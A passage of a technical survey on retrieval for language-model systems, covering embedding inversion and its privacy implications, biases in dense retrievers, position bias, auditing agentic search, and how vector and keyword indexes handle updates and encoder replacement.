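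The attack also works on newer encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested it in November on texts of 60 to 80 characters. From embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered the exact text of 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions. The health prompts were questions people might type to a chatbot, not medical records, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) does not need a new model for each encoder, but it aims to recover a text's main content, not its exact words.

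A company that sends only vectors to an outside database is therefore not keeping its texts private. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text itself. They found that adding a little random noise cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while lowering retrieval quality by about 2%. But noise may not stop a determined attacker, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack designed for noisy vectors. A keyword index is no more private, since it stores the words openly, but people are less likely to mistake it for safe storage.

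Recovering a passage from its vector doesn't explain its rank. The developer already has the passage, and the attack only shows that the vector contains enough information to rebuild it. A search uses only the information that affects the vector's dot product with the query vector. In the villain example, the question's vector is (2, 1, 0), so the third number in each passage vector doesn't affect the score, although it could help an attacker reconstruct the passage.

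### Biases found by testing

Developers can also learn how an encoder behaves without looking inside it, by changing one thing about a text and seeing how its score changes. Fayyaz and colleagues did this with 250 questions built from facts in Wikipedia articles. They found that the dense retrievers they tested gave higher scores to texts that

- were short, such as a single sentence about an episode of *The Simpsons* compared with the same sentence followed by a plot summary;
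- had the answer near the beginning;
- spelled a name exactly as the query did;
- repeated the name in the query.

A further test combined these biases. In one pair of texts, for the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one text repeated the title three times without naming the publisher. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. Six single-vector retrievers ranked the text with the answer higher in at most 2.4% of such pairs. A larger one, ReasonIR-8B, did so in 8.0%, and the multi-vector ColBERT in 7.6%.

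Real documents rarely bury a fact among sentences about an unrelated town, so these figures describe a worst case. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test BM25, which has three of the four biases by design. It gives higher scores to exact matches and repeated query words, and usually to shorter texts. These preferences are written in its formula, where a developer can see them and adjust k1 and b. Nobody chose the encoders' preferences, and finding them took an experiment.

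BM25 avoids the bias towards early mentions because it ignores where words appear. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measured this on web texts of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions about the beginning, middle or end of each text. The table shows ranking scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
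| BGE-M3 (single vector) | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| ColBERTv2 (multi-vector) | 88.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| BGE reranker | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

The last two systems were tested on fewer questions, so only the change along each row is comparable across the whole table. The reranker's steady scores suggest that it can correct this bias if the first search returns the right text at all.

The effect grows with document length. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten embedding models in ten languages. On documents of up to 512 tokens, the average model scored 18% lower at its worst position than at its best. On documents of nearly 2,000 tokens, the gap was 41%. Most models favoured the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end. The wider gap on longer documents is another reason to split them into short passages.

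Training data seems to be a major cause of position bias. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on sets of about 41,000 examples, with the answers at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or evenly spread. The models came to favour the position they had seen most often. Spreading the answers evenly reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% without a clear loss of accuracy. Developers can therefore reduce this bias, but they must retrain the encoder and encode the collection again.

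### What keyword search hides

Only someone who runs the search engine can see how much each word added to a page's BM25 score. A developer who sends queries to a commercial search engine sees the results, but not the scores or how the company calculates them. Since Google's ranking also uses embeddings, a page may rank first for reasons other than the words it shares with the query. Tools such as *Xetrieval* can't explain these rankings, because they need the embeddings, which these services don't provide.

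When a language model writes the query, the query itself also needs explaining. BM25 can show that a text matched on "LocoRoco", but not that Yang and colleagues' agent had guessed the game's name. The model's written reasoning may reveal such a guess, if the developer has access to it. SPLADE has a similar problem, because a neural network produces the words and weights used in its score.

A readable query lets a person find a mistake in a search and try a better query. A developer who sees that an agent searched for the wrong game can correct it without knowing why it guessed that game.

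### Replacing the ranked list with a record of steps

*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) proposes giving up the ranked list of passages. In its system, READ, an agent can search a document for lines that match a pattern, list its headings, and read up to 400 lines at a time. The same step always returns the same lines, so an auditor can repeat the agent's steps and see what it saw.

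Tamang and colleagues tested READ on a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. About 87% of its lines are table rows, and the unit for a figure, lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), typically appears in a header 13 lines above it. Splitting the report into passages can separate a figure from its unit, and using the wrong unit makes the figure wrong by a factor of 100. They therefore copied the unit and year headers into each passage for the other systems, but 29% of passages with figures still had no year. All systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 51 questions.

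| System | Correct (%) | All figures found in retrieved text (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 58.8 | 58.0 | $0.058 |
| BM25 | 51.0 | 67.3 | $0.020 |
| Hybrid with reranker | 29.4 | 72.0 | $0.022 |
| Agent with vector search | 27.5 | 42.6 | $0.050 |
| Vector search | 15.7 | 47.9 | $0.023 |

Fetching 16 passages instead of 8 raised vector search to 35.3%, still well below READ. The difference between READ and BM25 could easily be due to chance, since READ alone was right on 13 questions and BM25 alone on 9. BM25 also cost a third as much.

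The test has other weaknesses. It covers one document and uses a small encoder, BGE-base. Tamang and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, and an earlier version with 25 questions showed no significant differences. They report that they then added questions on parts of the report the first set had neglected, knowing these were hard for systems that search passages. Two simpler versions of READ, one without the list of headings and one with plain text matching, each scored 66.7%.

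In an informal trial, a system's record of its steps helped to locate an error. Asked about loans with interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent, the system gave the wrong rates. The record showed that it had found the right lines, but the conversion from PDF had moved the decimal points into other cells, so the text read 1100 and 1000. A developer who saw only the answer might have spent days adjusting the search.

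Tamang and colleagues note that a passage search can also keep such a record by storing the passages it returned. A vector search is also repeatable if the encoder and index stay the same. READ also records the agent's search patterns and the lines it chose to read, which show how it reached the evidence. But figures in READ's answers appeared in the retrieved text less often than figures in BM25's answers did, so an auditor would still need to check each figure against the lines the agent read.

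## Keeping the index up to date

If the index is out of date, a search can return the passage that best matches the question and still lead to a wrong answer. Texts need updating when facts change, for instance when a country elects a new president. If a developer switches to a better encoder, its vectors won't match the stored ones. The encoder may also need retraining to handle names coined after its training ended. Keyword search needs updated texts too, but it has no encoder to replace or retrain.

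### Swapping one collection for another

The test with 82 world leaders, described at the start, shows that replacing the texts is enough to change the answers. Lewis and colleagues used a template to write a question for each post, such as "Who is the President of Peru?", and swapped the indexes without retraining anything. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Index built from | Leaders of 2016 | Leaders of 2018 |
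|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70 | 4 |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12 | 68 |

With only 82 questions, each figure could be off by up to ten points, but the gaps are about 60 points, so the system evidently followed the retrieved passages rather than what BART had learned in training. However, the questions name the post rather than the person, so they did not test how the encoder handles a new name in a query.

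The test also replaced the whole index, although few of the 21 million passages concerned a change of leader. Updating only the changed passages takes less computation, but a single edit can affect many of them. If a program cuts articles into blocks of 100 words, a new sentence at the top of an article shifts every later boundary, and the encoder must re-encode every passage after it. Cutting at paragraphs or headings avoids most of this re-encoding.

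### Adding and deleting in an inverted-file index

To add a vector to an inverted-file index, Faiss finds the nearest centroid and appends the vector to that centroid's list. Deleting is harder because the lists are unordered. Douze and colleagues note that finding a vector by its identifier may require a scan unless Faiss also keeps a table of vector locations, which takes extra memory. Other systems leave the vector in place, record its identifier as deleted, and check this record before returning results. *InSituANN* (2026) works this way. It also puts new vectors in a small buffer beside each list, and a background job later builds a new index without the deleted vectors.

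The centroids stay fixed as new vectors are added to the index. If a manufacturer buys an insurance company and adds all of its documents at once, nearly all the new vectors go into the few lists with the nearest centroids, and every search that touches those lists becomes slow. Those centroids are also no longer in the middle of their lists' vectors, so a search is more likely to pick the wrong lists. The short codes of product quantization also become less accurate. *Incremental IVF Index Maintenance for Streaming Vector Search* (2024) treats uneven lists and outdated centroids as separate problems because some repairs fix only one of them.

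*SPFresh* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested an index that was built from 1.5 million image vectors and then had another half a million added. Its recall was more than a percentage point lower than that of an index built from all two million at once, and its slowest searches took four times as long.

Rebuilding the index fixes both problems but takes a lot of time and memory for large indexes. According to Xu and colleagues, rebuilding DiskANN, a graph index stored on disk, takes two days on 32 processor cores with 1,100 GB of memory for a billion vectors. *DeDrift* (2023) describes repairs that need less computation. One moves each centroid to the average of the vectors now in its list, without moving any vectors. Another reclusters only the vectors in the largest lists and some other lists.

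SPFresh repairs the lists continuously. It splits lists that grow too long, merges lists that become too short, and then checks neighbouring lists for vectors that are now closer to another centroid. Suppose two centroids lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and SPFresh splits the second list into lists with centroids at 7 and 14. A vector at 4 was closer to 0 than to 10, but it is now closer to 7, so it has to move. Only vectors near a boundary can be affected, which keeps the repair small. SPFresh needed about 10 GB of memory and two cores for these repairs.

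### Adding and deleting in a graph

Adding a vector to an HNSW graph takes one search. The index finds the new vector's nearest neighbours and links it to some of them in both directions. If a neighbour then has too many links, the index drops some.

Deletion is difficult because each vector stores only its outgoing links. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT* that the index has no record of which other vectors link to a deleted one, so it would have to scan the graph to find them or store every link twice. Removing a vector can also cut a path. If A links to B and B links to C, a search may no longer find C once B is gone. Many systems therefore only mark the vector as deleted and still use it to reach other vectors, but it continues to take up places in the search's list of candidates. Faiss doesn't support deletion from its HNSW index, according to Douze and colleagues.

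In *FreshDiskANN*, Singh, Subramanya and colleagues (2021) showed that simple repairs don't preserve the graph's search quality. They deleted a random 5% of a million vectors, put the same vectors back, and repeated this 20 times. Index recall kept falling for HNSW and two other graph indexes, even though the collection was the same after every round.

The graph was losing links because HNSW's rule for making links point in different directions drops a vector's link to another vector if a neighbour it has already kept is closer to that other vector. Singh and colleagues required the neighbour to be closer by a set factor. Suppose the two vectors are at distance 10 and the kept neighbour is at distance 9 from the linked vector. The ordinary rule drops the link because 9 is less than 10. With a factor of 1.2, the neighbour would have to be within 10 / 1.2 = 8.3, so the link stays. Whenever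 a vector was deleted, they also linked the vectors that had pointed to it to the vectors it had pointed to. With both changes, recall stayed stable over 50 rounds of updates, even when each round replaced half of the vectors.

This repair is slow because it requires a pass over the whole graph. On ten million vectors, Wu and colleagues measured 0.07 milliseconds per insertion and 1.01 per deletion in FreshDiskANN's type of graph. Their own method runs a short search to find most of the vectors that link to the deleted one and reconnects those. It also gives every vector a version number that each link to it must match. Deleting a vector raises its number, so searches ignore any old links that the repair missed. They report that a deletion then takes nearly the same time as an insertion.

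### How fast an index can take in changes

FreshDiskANN keeps most of the graph on disk and puts new vectors in a small graph in memory. A search goes through both graphs and skips deleted vectors, while a background job merges the changes into the disk graph. Merging changes to 10% of the index takes about a tenth as long as rebuilding it. The table lists update rates that developers have reported for such systems during searches.

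| System | Vectors | Updates per second | Searches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshDiskANN (2021) | almost 1 billion | 1,800 insertions and 1,800 deletions | 1,000 |
| SPFresh (2023) | about 1 billion | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| OdinANN (2026) | 1 billion | 1,100 insertions | 5,000 |
| Yi (2026) | 100 million | 1,600 | 4,800 |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the machines and accuracy targets differed. Guo and Lu designed *OdinANN* mainly to keep search performance steady. They found that merging in the style of FreshDiskANN raised the typical search time by 54%, because the merge competes with searches for the disk. OdinANN instead writes each new vector straight to the disk graph, which takes twice the disk space.

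OdinANN still merges deletions in batches, and Liu, He and Tang (2026), in *Efficient and Effective In-place Graph-based Vector Index Updates*, worked out how this limits it. Each update costs time once when it arrives and again in the merge, so the highest rate the system can sustain is

1 / (1 / arrival rate + 1 / merge rate)

On 100 million vectors with ten processor cores, OdinANN could process 1,512 arriving updates per second and merge 3,820 per second. Because each update needs both steps, it could sustain 1,083 updates per second. Liu and colleagues' system, Yi, applies both insertions and deletions directly. In their comparison, SPFresh eventually took in updates about as fast as Yi, but its index recall started at 67.8% and it answered a quarter as many searches as Yi.

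Average recall can also hide failures on individual queries. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) ran FreshDiskANN through a standard sequence of 32 insertion steps, 10 deletion steps and 33 rounds of searches, with settings that gave an average index recall of 0.99 at the start. Over the sequence, 18.5% of the queries fell below 0.99, and the worst found none of the right neighbours. Retuning the settings at each stage restored the average. The tests were run by the developers of a competing method.

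A rate of 1,600 updates per second is 138 million a day, which is more than most collections need. But the tests used image vectors of 96 or 128 numbers, and text embeddings are often ten times as long. Encoding is also likely to be the slower step. DPR's encoder processed about 660 passages per second on eight graphics processors. Hardware has improved since 2020, but encoders have also grown.

### Segments in a keyword engine

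A keyword engine adds new texts without changing its main index. It collects them in memory, builds a small, complete inverted index from them, called a segment, and searches it alongside the older ones. Elasticsearch does this every second by default, according to its developer, Elastic, as long as someone has searched the index in the last 30 seconds. It can do this more often, but Elastic warns that the resulting segments are less efficient. A background job merges small segments into larger ones and drops deleted texts.

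Merging two inverted indexes is simple because the engine just joins the two lists for each word. BM25 calculates a word's rarity from current counts, so adding insurance documents automatically makes "premium" a less distinctive word. The settings k1 and b may need tuning again if the new texts are much longer or shorter. Indexing is also fast: Lucene indexed about 11,700 of DPR's passages per second.

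Vectors can use the same scheme. *Anserini Gets Dense Retrieval* (2023) describes how Lucene, on which Elasticsearch runs, builds a separate HNSW graph for each segment. After the encoder produces a new vector, the vector is searchable about as soon as a new word would be. But each search has to cover every graph, and merging graphs is harder than joining lists because vectors in one graph need links to those in the other. *FGIM* (2026) offers a faster way to merge graphs than inserting vectors one by one, though its advantage shrinks as the number of graphs grows.

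### Replacing the encoder

Vectors from different encoders aren't comparable, so a company that changes its encoder usually encodes every text again, builds a second index, checks it, and switches to it.

Re-encoding a collection of ordinary size is cheap. Suppose a company has 500,000 documents of 1,200 tokens each, or 600 million tokens. When OpenAI launched text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large in January 2024, it charged 2 and 13 cents per million tokens. At those prices, re-encoding the documents would cost $12 with the small model and $78 with the large one. The cost grows in proportion to the collection, so 87 million web pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $11,300 with the large model. The company must also store both the old and new indexes and send every change to both until it switches to the new one.

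An adapter tries to avoid this work by translating between the two sets of vectors. The developer encodes a sample of texts with both encoders and looks for the rotation R that brings the new vectors closest to the old ones, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ |R × new vector − old vector|²

Suppose the new encoder's vectors were the old ones rotated by 90 degrees. A passage at (1, 0) in the old index would be at (0, 1) in the new one. A new query at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.9 with the passage's new vector but only 0.2 with its old one. Rotating the query back gives (0.9, −0.2), which scores 0.9 with the old vector. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) proposes using such a rotation to update the stored data instead of converting the query. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so some adapters that convert vectors between encoders are small neural networks.

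Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trained adapters on 20,000 texts from collections of a million and reported 95% to 99% of the recall that full re-encoding would give. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, object that this is the wrong comparison, because keeping the old encoder is also an option. In one of their tests, on a million web passages, the old encoder's recall@10 was 83.4% and the new one's was 88.1%. An adapter must therefore reach 94.7% of the new encoder's recall to match the old encoder, and the best of the five kinds they tested reached 64%.

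Across 15 pairs of encoders, Zhao and colleagues found only one, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and its 8-billion-parameter version, for which an adapter beat the old encoder, and then by at most 0.4 points. The two studies' results differ partly because they measured success differently. Vejendla used whole documents as queries and counted a text as correct if the new encoder ranked it among the nearest. Zhao and colleagues used real questions and passages that people had judged relevant, which is closer to what a RAG system needs. Some adapters may do better on other pairs, but a developer should compare any adapter with the old encoder before using it.

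Another method uses the old encoder and index to fetch perhaps 50 candidate passages for each query. It then encodes those passages with the new encoder, if it hasn't already done so, and reranks them. On the same pair, Zhao and colleagues came within 0.2 points of the new encoder's recall after re-encoding only 26% of the collection.

They also showed how to estimate this share in advance. If every query fetched K random passages from a collection of N, the share encoded after m queries would be

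1 − (1 − K / N)^m

If each query drew its 50 candidates at random from a million passages, 6,980 queries would retrieve about 29% of the passages at least once. The real figure is lower because some passages are candidates for many queries. Encoding 50 passages took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics processor, which is a noticeable delay for users. Encoding passages only when a query retrieves them also just postpones the work, because the company can't retire the old index until it has encoded every passage.

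Encoders whose vectors stay compatible across versions would remove the problem. Nemotron 3.5 Embed kept its predecessor's text embeddings unchanged. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that switching embeddings could take months or even quarters, because other models that used them as inputs needed retraining. The system's developers train each new version together with a simple transformation that approximates the previous version's vectors, and saw no loss in live tests. Those vectors fed ranking models, so the result may not carry over to passage search.

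### Names newer than the encoder

Re-encoding the documents doesn't help with a name that is also missing from the new encoder's training data. Keyword search adds a row for the new name to the inverted index and gives it a high weight because it is rare.

An encoder splits an unfamiliar name into known pieces and builds a vector from those pieces and the surrounding words. Retrieval can be worse when a new name reuses an old word. Before November 2021, "Omicron" mostly meant a Greek letter, so an encoder trained on earlier texts would probably place a question about the coronavirus variant far from reports on it.

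The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. Vejendla found that the adapter's failures included rare names, but that result is about translating between encoders. Sciavolino and colleagues' birthplace test showed that an encoder can learn to match names it hasn't seen. BM25's lead on company documents suggests that current encoders often don't do this well, but those tests don't separate the effect of newness from other factors.

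If a user asks about "the new Covid variant", a language model that writes keyword queries may not know the variant's name and would then need to search for it first.

### Fetching the pages

Most of the difference in freshness between web search engines and vector indexes comes from how often a company fetches pages. If a crawler visits a page once a day, it detects a change 12 hours late on average. Elasticsearch then adds about a second of delay. A vector index adds the time to encode the passage, a fraction of a second, and to insert it, which took under a millisecond in FreshDiskANN. If the same crawler fed both indexes, the difference between them would be hard to notice. A company that indexes its own documents doesn't need a crawler, since its software can send each document to the index when someone saves it.

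In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) showed early on that fresh pages help. They wrote 600 questions, including some whose answers change often and some that rest on a false premise. Language models without search did badly on both kinds, and adding Google results to the prompt, sorted by date, made the answers much more accurate. This doesn't show that keyword search is better than vector search, because the study didn't test an equally fresh vector index. Komeili and colleagues' main comparison of Bing with Faiss couldn't measure the effect of freshness, because both searched the same frozen copy of the web.

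A fair test would send one stream of news articles to a keyword index and a vector index and ask about the same events an hour, a day and a month after publication. Half of the questions would depend on names coined after the encoder was trained, and half on older names that are equally rare in the collection. If vector search trailed keyword search only at one hour, the vector index would be updating too slowly. If it trailed by the same amount at every delay, but only on the new names, the encoder would be the cause, and updating the index faster wouldn't help.
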